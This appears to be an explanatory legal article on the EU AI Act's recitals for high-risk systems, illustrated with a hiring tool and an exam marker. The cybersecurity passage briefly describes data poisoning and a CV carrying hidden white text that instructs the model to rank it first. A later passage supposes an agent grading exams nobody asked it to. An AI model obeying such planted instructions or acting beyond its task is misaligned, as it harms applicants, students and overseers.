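# The EU AI Act's recitals on high-risk systems: requirements, the supply chain, and deployers' duties

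## What the recitals are and what legal weight they carry

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of practices, sets detailed requirements for the AI systems it classes as high-risk, and has lighter rules for some others. The binding rules are in its 113 articles and their annexes. The recitals are the 180 numbered paragraphs that precede the articles and give the legislature's reasons for the Act, which Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires it to state.

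Recitals 64 to 96 cover what the makers of high-risk systems must build in, how responsibility passes along the supply chain, and what the organisations that use these systems must do. They contain sentences that look like instructions to, for example, an employer that buys software to rank job applicants, a company that turns a general-purpose assistant into an exam marker, or a city that screens benefit applications by computer. EU law is fairly settled on whether such sentences bind anyone, but applying the rule to a particular sentence is often harder.

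### High-risk systems and the people responsible for them

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, the marking of students and decisions on public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate them.

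The Act divides most of the duties between two roles:

- The provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.
- The deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

A city whose own staff write its screening software is both its provider and its deployer. Much depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside that purpose that can be expected from predictable human behaviour. A substantial modification, roughly an unplanned change after release that affects compliance or the intended purpose, can make someone else the provider.

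The procedures behind these duties come from the New Legislative Framework, the common rules for product legislation that the EU adopted in 2008. The Act states its requirements in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. European standards bodies supply the detail in harmonised standards, which they adopt at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, but providers may show compliance in another way. Before a system is sold or first used, it must undergo a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements. Depending on the system, the provider carries out the assessment itself or an outside organisation, called a notified body, takes part. The provider then signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking.

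The recitals run in nearly the same order as the articles:

| Recitals | Subject | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 66 | The requirements as a whole; overlap with product laws | 8 |
| 65 | Risk management | 9 |
| 67–70 | Data, bias and privacy | 10 (and 4a since July 2026) |
| 71 | Technical documentation and logs | 11, 12, 18, 19 |
| 72 | Information for deployers | 13 |
| 73 | Human oversight | 14 |
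| 74–78 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 |
| 79–81 | The provider's general duties, accessibility, quality management | 16, 17 |
| 82–83 | Representatives, importers and distributors | 22–24 |
| 84–90 | Responsibility along the supply chain | 25 |
| 91–95 | Deployers' duties | 26 |
| 96 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | 27 |

Not every article has a matching recital. No recital in this group explains why Article 20 obliges a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules.

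### What a recital can and cannot do

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out the legal weight of recitals in cases about farming. In *Casa Fleischhandel* (Case 215/88, 1989), the Court held that a recital may help to interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998), it held that the preamble to an EU act has no binding force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the act's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (C-136/04, 2005), it also ruled out using a preamble to interpret a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording.

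Recitals still have considerable influence under this rule. When an article can be read in more than one way, a recital can determine which reading applies, and the Act uses many words that are open to several readings, such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently".

A recent case on automated decisions shows why it matters whether a right described in a recital also has a basis in an article. Recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Article 22(3), which sets out safeguards against such decisions, lists human intervention, the chance to express a view and the chance to contest the decision, but not an explanation. Lawyers argued for years over whether the right existed. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after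 an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It based that right on Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The result is close to what the recital describes, but claimants can now rely on an article for it. The legislature avoided a repeat of this argument in the AI Act by putting a right to an explanation in its own article, Article 86, to which recital 93 refers.

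The verbs also reflect this difference. Article 9(2) provides that the risk management system "shall" be understood as a continuous process throughout the AI system's life. Recital 65 uses "should" in an almost identical sentence.

The Joint Practical Guide of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, a manual for people who draft EU legislation, tells them to give concise reasons for the main provisions in the recitals, without reproducing or paraphrasing those provisions. It also tells them to keep rules and political exhortations out of the recitals. Recital 74 does not follow this guidance. It encourages the Commission and various "stakeholders" to give due consideration to reducing risks, and it states that "providers are urged" to communicate performance figures to deployers clearly and without misleading statements.

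The first of these exhortations is weaker than the binding text. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13(2) requires those instructions to be complete, correct and clear. A provider that gives an employer misleading accuracy figures has therefore broken an article, and it cannot defend itself by arguing that recital 74 only urges it to do better. The guide is advice to drafters, so a recital that ignores it is still useful for interpretation. Many other recitals ignore it too. Recital 67, for example, repeats the standard for data sets in Article 10(3) nearly word for word.

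### How the recitals came to be written

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, and Parliament confirmed its own on 14 June 2023. Five rounds of negotiation between the institutions followed, the last from 6 to 8 December 2023. These dates come from the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), a note that the Council's presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors in January.

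The note also shows some of the bargaining behind the recitals. The Act's statement of purpose mentions democracy, the rule of law and the environment, but the Council got later references to risk limited to health, safety and fundamental rights. That is why these three terms recur in recitals 64 to 96. Parliament wanted certain deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights, and the institutions settled on what the Council presidency called a "light version" of that duty. They also added rules for general-purpose AI, including a duty on providers to help companies that build high-risk systems on top of their general-purpose systems.

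The political negotiations did not go into the recitals in detail, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *What does the Act say, and what has changed*. Belgium took over the Council presidency on 1 January 2024 and organised a series of technical meetings that month to produce a consolidated text, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*. The Council presidency said this work was meant to align the recitals with the articles agreed in December.

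If officials adjusted the recitals after the deal to fit the articles, a recital that goes further than its article is more likely to be a leftover or a slip than a separate bargain. But some recitals clearly express part of what the negotiators meant to agree. Parliament and the Council adopted the whole text, recitals included, and the presidency relied on a recital in its own note to explain that the definition of an AI system leaves out simple traditional software.

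### The postponement of 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and on 8 July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union adopted an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, before the first deadline, and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

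The amended Article 111(2) exempts a system from the rules if it was on sale or in use before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, the date that counts is that of the first unit of a given type and model, so a provider can go on selling further copies of an unchanged system. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

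In recitals 2 and 40 of the Omnibus, the legislature argues that late standards, late guidance and the late creation of national authorities would together have raised the cost of compliance so much that the old date was no longer justified. The lack of authorities was a more serious problem than the lack of standards. Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act's negotiation for Parliament, pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary and the Act can apply without them, but that it cannot work without national enforcement bodies. Many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs. Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents the companies that test and certify products, complained about this in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), adding that no assessment body can be notified until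 the national structures exist.

Taidi's point about notified bodies matters most for products. Within Annex III, recital 43 of the Omnibus links outside assessment only to biometric systems, so makers of hiring or exam-marking tools will assess their own systems. In 2026 they lacked detailed guidance on how to do this, and many countries had no authority to oversee them.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 1 September 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the delay does not address the Act's difficulties, which lie in its design, and that the Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". Standards meant to cover healthcare, policing and education alike may be close to meaningless for any one of them. Few notified bodies are competent under several product laws at once, and a company that does not know which assessment applies to it may still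 not know by the new date.

This judgment is persuasive about the postponement, since setting a new date does not produce a standard, but it is too harsh on the Omnibus as a whole. The amending regulation also narrowed what counts as a safety component, specified the help that an original provider owes a new one, and changed how deployers may combine their impact assessment with the one required by data protection law. These substantive changes affect how the older recitals should be read.

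An amending act changes the original law's articles and annexes but not its recitals. The Omnibus has 47 recitals of its own and left those of the AI Act unchanged, so some of the 2024 recitals no longer fit the text they introduce. Recital 70 explains why providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The Omnibus deleted Article 10(5), which contained this rule, moved the rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. The reasons for the wider rule are in recital 9 of the Omnibus. Recital 64 still uses machinery as an example of a product to which the Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. Since July 2026, most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules instead.

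### Four relations between a recital and its article

Because a recital has effect only through an article, the useful exercise is to lay the two side by side. A recital can stand in one of four relations to its article:

- It repeats the article. Recital 13 defines a deployer in nearly the same words as Article 3(4), and nothing would change if it were missing.
- It explains the article, by giving a reason or by helping to choose between readings that the words allow. Recital 57 gives the reason why hiring tools are on the list: they can affect people's careers and livelihoods.
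- It adds something that the article lacks. Recital 177 would bring older systems under the Act after a significant change in "design or intended purpose", but Article 111(2) mentions only design. The legislature rewrote that paragraph in 2026 and still left purpose out. Under *Casa Fleischhandel* the recital cannot supply the missing condition.
- It narrows the article. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Under recital 12, the definition should not cover systems that only execute rules written by people.

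Recitals that narrow an article cause the most trouble. The word "infers" is open enough for a court to accept the limit in recital 12 as an interpretation. But under *Nilsson*, a recital cannot create an exception that has no basis in the article's wording, and a provider that relies on such an exception does so at its own risk. Whether a recital interprets an article or makes an exception to it depends on the wording. A long recital may repeat its article in one sentence and narrow it in the next, so each sentence has to be compared with the article separately.

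## A hiring tool: what its maker must build in

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. An employer uploads a job description and several hundred CVs and gets back an ordered list. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied such a system with software and compliance staff at a bank in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, and divided it into five stages. The software extracts facts from each CV, converts the text into vectors (lists of numbers that a computer can compare), scores each applicant by how closely the vectors match those of the job description, and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

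Annex III lists recruitment, and the tool profiles people, so the company cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3). From 2 December 2027 it must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Recitals 64 to 78 give the reasons for these requirements.

### The requirements as a whole

Recital 66 lists the requirements and justifies them under trade law on the ground that no less restrictive measure was reasonably available, which is of little use to the company. Recital 64 is slightly more useful because under it a provider's measures should be "proportionate and effective", whereas Article 8(1) does not mention proportionality. Where an article asks for an "appropriate" measure, the company can cite Recital 64 to argue that a very costly test would add too little, but it cannot use the recital to skip a requirement.

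The rest of recital 64 is about products that fall under both the Act and a product law, such as machinery and medical devices. According to the recital, these product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI, so both sets of rules must apply together. For machinery, this has been out of date since the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The legislature moved it because the two regimes might overlap, according to recital 42 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission's replacement requirements for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028.

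Medical devices are still in Section A, but the principle is weaker there too. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union added Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does. In those cases, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements. The hiring tool is high-risk because of its use, so none of this affects it.

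### Foreseeable misuse

Article 9 requires the company to look for risks throughout the tool's life, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under Article 3(13), such misuse can result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Recital 65 mentions only "readily predictable human behaviour". The difference could matter if an employer connects the ranking to applicant-tracking software that rejects everyone below a certain score before a recruiter has looked at the list. The article covers that interaction, and the company cannot rely on the recital's narrower wording to ignore it.

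A later sentence in recital 65 is harder to place. According to this sentence, dealing with foreseeable misuse should not call for "specific additional training for the high-risk AI system", although the recital encourages providers to consider such training. Article 9 contains no such limit, and it is unclear who or what would receive the training:

- If the sentence means retraining the model, it conflicts with Article 9(5)(a). That provision requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified and evaluated, as far as technically feasible, through design and development. Retraining is a design measure and is often feasible.
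- If it means teaching the employer's staff, it fits Article 9(5)(c), which requires training for deployers only "where appropriate". A court could accept the recital as guidance on when training is not appropriate.

The words "for the high-risk AI system" suggest the reading about the model, but only the reading about staff fits the article well. Under *Nilsson*, the company would be unwise to treat the sentence as an exemption from retraining, though it may not need one. If employers are likely to use the tool to choose whom to dismiss, and the company can prevent this by blocking uploads of staff files, Article 9 does not require retraining as well. Article 9(3) also limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information.

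Under Recital 65, providers should also involve experts and external stakeholders "when relevant". Article 9 does not require this. Consulting a disability organisation before releasing a hiring tool would be sensible, but failing to do so is not in itself a breach.

### Data that represent the applicants

Article 10(3) requires training and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". Recital 67 supports reading that qualification as covering only completeness and errors, because it refers to data being "to the best extent possible complete and free of errors" and leaves out relevance and representativeness. The company can therefore excuse some missing entries in old CVs by showing that it did what it could. It cannot excuse a data set with almost no older applicants in the same way, although it can still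 argue about what "sufficiently" means.

The recital also explains that the qualification is there so that the demand for complete and correct data does not prevent providers from using techniques that protect privacy. If the company removes names or adds small random changes to dates of birth, the data becomes less complete or less exact, but this alone does not breach Article 10.

An invented example shows why the composition of the data matters. The tool classifies 10,000 applicants as meeting a job's requirements or not, and the company compares the results with the correct answers.

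| Illustration | Applicants | Accuracy | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 93% | 8,370 | 630 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 63% | 630 | 370 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 |

The company could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy even though the tool misjudges more than a third of group B, which supplies a tenth of the applicants and 37% of the errors. The test data may even match the real applicants perfectly, since group B is a tenth of them, so proportional data are not enough. The company needs enough people from each relevant group to measure that group's error rate, and it has to look at the groups separately. Article 10(3) supports this reading because it requires the data to have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

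Recital 67 also explains the "feedback loops" that Article 10(2)(f) mentions only briefly. If the tool ranks group B too low, employers hire fewer people from it. If the company then trains the next version on those hiring decisions, the new version learns from data in which successful applicants rarely come from group B. According to the recital, such biases tend to grow gradually and amplify existing discrimination. Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible.

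Under recital 68, providers "should be able to access" high-quality data sets, for instance through the common data spaces that the Commission is setting up, but Article 10 gives the company no right to anyone's data. Recital 69 describes an alternative, which is to send the algorithm to the data. Several employers could each train the model on their own CVs and return only the changes to the model, so that the CVs stay with the employers. Data protection law applies in both cases.

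### Using sensitive data to find bias

To find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the company may need to know which people belong to that minority. Data protection law normally forbids processing special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, but the GDPR allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Recital 70 treats correcting bias as such a reason. Sex and age are not special categories, so the company can test for bias by sex or age under the ordinary data protection rules.

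The recital still describes a permission for providers of high-risk systems alone, although Article 4a now extends it to deployers and to other AI systems. Recital 9 of the Omnibus explains that bias can also arise from how a deployer uses a system, or in systems that are not high-risk. An employer may now check its own shortlists for ethnic bias where strictly necessary, but Article 4a(2) does not oblige it to. Article 10(2) does require the company that makes the tool to look for bias.

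Everyone who uses the permission must meet the same conditions. They may use it only if they cannot detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. They must restrict access to authorised people, apply up-to-date security, and record why the processing was strictly necessary. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and may not share it with other parties. The ban on sharing makes cooperation awkward, because an employer that discovers a problem can send the company its findings but not the ethnic data behind them.

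### What the employer must be able to understand

The company must document the tool and design it to keep logs, which are automatic records of events. Recital 71 repeats most of this from Articles 11 and 12 in less detail. It gives no retention periods, but Articles 18 and 19 require the provider to keep the documentation for ten years and the logs under its control for at least six months. The Omnibus allows small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, to provide the technical documentation on a simplified form.

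Under Recital 72, high-risk systems should enable deployers "to understand how the AI system works", evaluate its functionality and understand its strengths and limitations. The corresponding Article 13(1) requires only enough transparency for deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. A recruiter can learn that a score of 80 means a close match with the job description, and that scores for career changers are unreliable, without knowing how the model computes them.

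Some tools would find the stricter standard nearly impossible to meet. Punzi and colleagues examined a system built on another company's general-purpose model and found that a provider may lack the information to explain it, because of commercial secrecy or because the workings of even an open model are hard to trace. Article 14(4)(a) supports part of the recital, since it requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, but a duty to reveal the inner workings has no similar support.

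Even Article 13 requires more than a generated explanation next to each score. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) analysed explanations that describe a small change which would have reversed a decision. In their example, a bank tells a rejected loan applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She naturally assumes that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model, either assumption may be false, and she could not tell this from the explanation.

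A recruiter could make the same mistake after reading that two more years of experience would have put a candidate on the shortlist. Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach a card stating the range within which an explanation holds and the conclusions readers should not draw from it. Article 13 does not require such a card, but providing one is a plausible way to comply, because information that leads readers to a wrong conclusion does little to help them interpret the output.

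Under Recital 72, instructions should also be in a language that the intended deployers easily understand, "as determined by the Member State concerned". Article 13 does not mention language or give member states the power to choose it. It does require the instructions to be comprehensible to deployers, which is reason enough to avoid a language they can't read.

### Whether a recruiter can catch the errors

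Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Recital 73 adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. In the hiring tool, such a limit might prevent the software from sending rejections without a recruiter's approval.

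Under the recital, the provider should also identify measures to "guarantee" that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. A software company cannot guarantee this for another firm's employees, and the Act makes the deployer responsible for staffing oversight.

A human reviewer may not stop an AI system from discriminating. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, report an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or had been programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system led to less gender-biased choices, although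 participants' own biases still had an effect. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Recruiters can notice that the software has misread a CV. Bias is harder to notice because it is a pattern across many decisions, which a recruiter looking at one candidate at a time does not see. To make oversight effective, as Article 14(1) requires, the company should probably build in a display of how often the tool shortlists people from different groups, since a warning about automation bias in the manual would not show recruiters the pattern.

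Recital 73 also explains a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The recital adds that they may come from the same organisation, and that it "could be sufficient" for the system's logs to record their checks automatically. Deployers then need no separate paperwork, but if the second person clicks "confirm" without looking at the image, the deployer has still broken the article, even though the log is in order. The rule does not apply to a hiring tool that only confirms that the person in a video interview is the one who applied.

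### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Recital 74 and Article 15 both require an appropriate level of accuracy, and the company must state that level in its instructions. The invented example above showed that a single accuracy figure can hide a tool's failure for one group. It can also hide how arbitrary the result is for an individual.

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) studies this second problem. A developer can usually train many models that are about equally accurate overall but make their mistakes on different people. The model the company sells might therefore reject an applicant whom another of these models would have shortlisted.

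To measure this, they take all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best one and count their answers for one person. The conflict ratio is the share of models that give the minority answer. If 60 of 100 models would shortlist an applicant and 40 would not, the ratio is 0.4. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

One experiment used COMPAS, an American data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. An exhaustive search found more than two million simple models of comparable accuracy, and about 52% of the people received a conflicting prediction from at least one of them. That figure sounds worse than it is, because a single conflicting prediction is enough to count a person. For the company, the more useful result is that 500 models, trained in the ordinary way with varied settings and data, already found conflicts for 48%. In another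 test, on artificial data, 200 models trained on varied samples revealed the conflicts better than 10,000 models trained on the same sample. Checking for arbitrariness therefore need not require an exhaustive search or thousands of models.

Frohnapfel and colleagues also argue that the Act requires providers to report performance for individuals, citing the words "specific persons" in Article 13(3)(b)(v) and Annex IV. The full phrase in both places is "specific persons or groups of persons", so separate figures for groups may well be enough, and Article 13 requires them only "when appropriate". The researchers acknowledge that a provider cannot know in advance who will apply. They propose giving the employer a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each applicant, so that a person can examine the doubtful cases. This goes beyond what the Act demands of deployers, but it would indicate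 to recruiters which results they should distrust, which the ranking alone does not.

### Robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions "fail-safe plans" without explaining them. Recital 75 explains that a system may need to interrupt its operation safely when it meets an anomaly or operates outside its set limits. The hiring tool could, for instance, pass a CV in an untested language to a recruiter instead of giving it a low score.

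Recital 76 covers deliberate attacks. Someone might corrupt the training data, or probe the model to find out whether that data included a particular person's CV. An applicant might also hide white text on a white background in a CV, instructing the model to rank it first. Article 15(5) lists similar attacks and requires protection against them where appropriate.

Recitals 77 and 78 connect these duties with the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. The recitals refer to that law only by description because Parliament and the Council had not yet adopted it when they finished the AI Act. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, provided the declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection required by Article 15 of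 the AI Act. For two years the AI Act contained this rule only in a recital, and the binding version was in Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Omnibus has now added it to Article 42(3) of the AI Act. According to recital 19 of the Omnibus, this makes the link more visible without changing the relationship between the two laws.

The shortcut covers only cybersecurity, so the company must still prove accuracy and robustness separately. It also applies only to products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act. Software that employers install will normally qualify, but a tool that the company offers purely as an online service may not. Recital 78 adds an exception for products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical. If the AI Act would let the provider assess such a product itself, the cybersecurity part must follow the Cyber Resilience Act's assessment procedure instead.

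### The missing standards

For most of these requirements, the company still has to decide what "appropriate" or "sufficiently" means. Harmonised standards are supposed to help, and the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. In its request, Frohnapfel and colleagues report, the Commission defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task and warned against confusing this with the percentage of correct answers. The standards were due in 2025, but by the time of their paper, in June 2026, publication had slipped to the second half of that year. The Omnibus then amended Article 40(2) to require the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together.

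In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the drafting of the standards more transparent. She addressed the Commission, which commissioned the standards, because the Ombudsman investigates maladministration in the EU's own institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private associations. The outcome matters directly to the hiring company because, if it follows a future harmonised standard on data quality, authorities will presume that its data are sufficiently representative. The committee that drafts the standard will then have had more influence than recital 67 on what "sufficiently representative" means.

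## An exam marker built on a general-purpose assistant: who is responsible

In a hypothetical case, a Canadian developer sells a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot that can summarise, draft and answer questions on almost any subject. An Irish importer brings it to the EU market and a distributor resells it. A training company buys access, writes instructions that make the assistant mark exam papers against a marking scheme, and sells the resulting exam marker to schools. One school uses it to grade its final exams.

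Under recital 79, a specific person, the provider, should take responsibility for a high-risk system, whether or not that person designed it. Here the provider will usually be the training company, even though the Canadian developer built almost all of the technology.

### When the assistant becomes high-risk

Annex III lists AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on this classification and invited comments until 23 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this category to marking that counts towards a final grade or otherwise affects a student's path. A tool that only comments on practice essays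 is not high-risk, but it becomes so if teachers are meant to use its reports to set grades. The Commission explains that having a teacher review every mark does not change the classification, because it depends on the system's purpose. A program that only averages existing marks can be exempt under Article 6(3).

The exam marker is therefore high-risk. It is harder to say whether the assistant was already high-risk when it left Canada. Under the draft, the assistant was already high-risk if the developer's sales material, terms and documentation present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the brochure shows a teacher using the assistant to mark final exams.

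The point about the brochure is sound, since Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's sales material. It is more doubtful that a developer's silence about a use shows that it intended that use. A developer that never mentions exams has not specified exam marking as a use, so marking exams with its assistant looks more like reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The classification guidelines will not be binding, even in their final form. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission also promised guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. It does not appear to have published either of these, or the final classification guidelines, yet.

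### The companies between the developer and the school

Suppose that the developer's brochure does advertise exam marking. The assistant is then high-risk when it enters the EU, and the developer is its provider. Article 16 requires the developer to meet the technical requirements, carry out the conformity assessment, register the system in an EU database and put its name and address on it. Three other companies have to check its paperwork:

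- The authorised representative is a person or company in the EU that the developer must appoint in writing before selling there. It verifies that the declaration of conformity and technical documentation exist, keeps them available for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the authorities why (Article 22).
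- The importer verifies that the developer has carried out the assessment, drawn up the documentation, affixed the CE marking and appointed a representative. It adds its own name and address (Article 23).
- The distributor verifies that the CE marking, declaration and instructions are there, that the developer and importer have given their names, and that the developer has a quality management system (Article 24).

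Neither the importer nor the distributor has to test whether the assistant marks well, but both must stop supplying it if they have reason to believe it breaks the rules. Under recital 83, a company that is both importer and distributor must perform both sets of duties.

If the developer sells only a general assistant that is not high-risk, Articles 22 to 24 do not apply, so the importer and distributor have nothing to check. Under the broader wording of Recital 82, providers outside the EU should appoint a representative before making "their AI systems" available, but the binding Article 22(1) covers only high-risk systems. The developer may still need a representative under Article 54 if it also makes the general-purpose model inside the assistant.

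### Accessibility and quality management

Whoever is the provider must make the marker accessible to people with disabilities. Recital 80 bases this duty on a United Nations convention and calls for "full and equal access" for everyone who uses AI or may be affected by it. The binding rule, Article 16(l), requires providers to meet accessibility requirements in accordance with two directives, one on public sector websites and apps (2016/2102) and one on certain consumer products and services (2019/882).

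Neither directive clearly covers the marker. Exam-marking software is not among the listed consumer products and services, and the directive on websites lets member states exempt most of what schools publish. If Article 16(l) applies only where the directives already do, the provider may have no accessibility duty. The recital supports a broader reading, in which the directives set the standard for every high-risk system. It also gives Article 16(l) an effect of its own, because the directives already apply within their own scope. Until a court decides, a cautious provider will make sure that a blind teacher can operate the marker with a screen reader.

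The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its product. Article 17 lists the requirements in thirteen points, which Recital 81 summarises. The recital adds that public authorities building a system for their own use may rely on quality rules adopted at national or regional level. Article 17 does not mention this, but a state school could still adopt its ministry's procedures under it, so the addition is harmless.

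The Omnibus made this duty lighter for smaller firms. Article 63 originally allowed only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, to comply with parts of Article 17 in a simplified way. Recital 28 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* extends this to all small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law means firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. The training company may well qualify. The Commission still has to specify which parts firms may simplify, and the requirements for the marker stay the same.

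### Three ways to become the provider

Recital 84 and Article 25(1) use nearly identical wording to describe three situations in which an importer, distributor, deployer or other third party takes over the provider's obligations.

| Article 25(1) | Example in the chain | New provider |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Putting one's name on a high-risk system | The distributor sells a finished exam marker under its own brand | Distributor |
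| (b) Substantially modifying a high-risk system | The school adds an unplanned function that grades spoken exams from recordings | School |
| (c) Changing the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk | The training company sets the general assistant to mark final exams | Training company |

The rule on names applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. Recital 84 repeats this phrase without explaining it. The distributor can pay the original provider to do the work, but it would be risky to assume that their contract also protects the distributor from the authorities.

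A system's purpose can change without any technical change. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, written for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that sends CVs to a general-purpose system with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the training company likewise becomes a provider through its marking instructions.

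Everyday use is less clear. In another of Schnurr's examples, university staff have an assistant write sample solutions and then grade the students' answers against them by hand. The assistant never processes the students' answers, but a faulty solution would distort every grade. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) considers it likely that a deployer who uses a general-purpose system in a high-risk area changes its purpose. If this were true of every teacher who pastes an exam answer into a chatbot, schools would become providers without having decided to use it for marking. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the school itself adopted the practice, for instance by instructing its staff to mark this way.

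Even that test fails with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. If a teacher asks an agent to prepare end-of-term reports and it grades exam papers to fill the gaps, nobody has chosen exam marking as a purpose. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases.

Under a separate rule in Article 25(3), a manufacturer that sells a high-risk safety component together with its product and under its own name counts as the component's provider. Recital 87 gives the same rule, which does not affect an exam marker.

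### When a changed system counts as a new one

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the technical requirements or change the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under Article 43(4), the modified system needs a new assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it.

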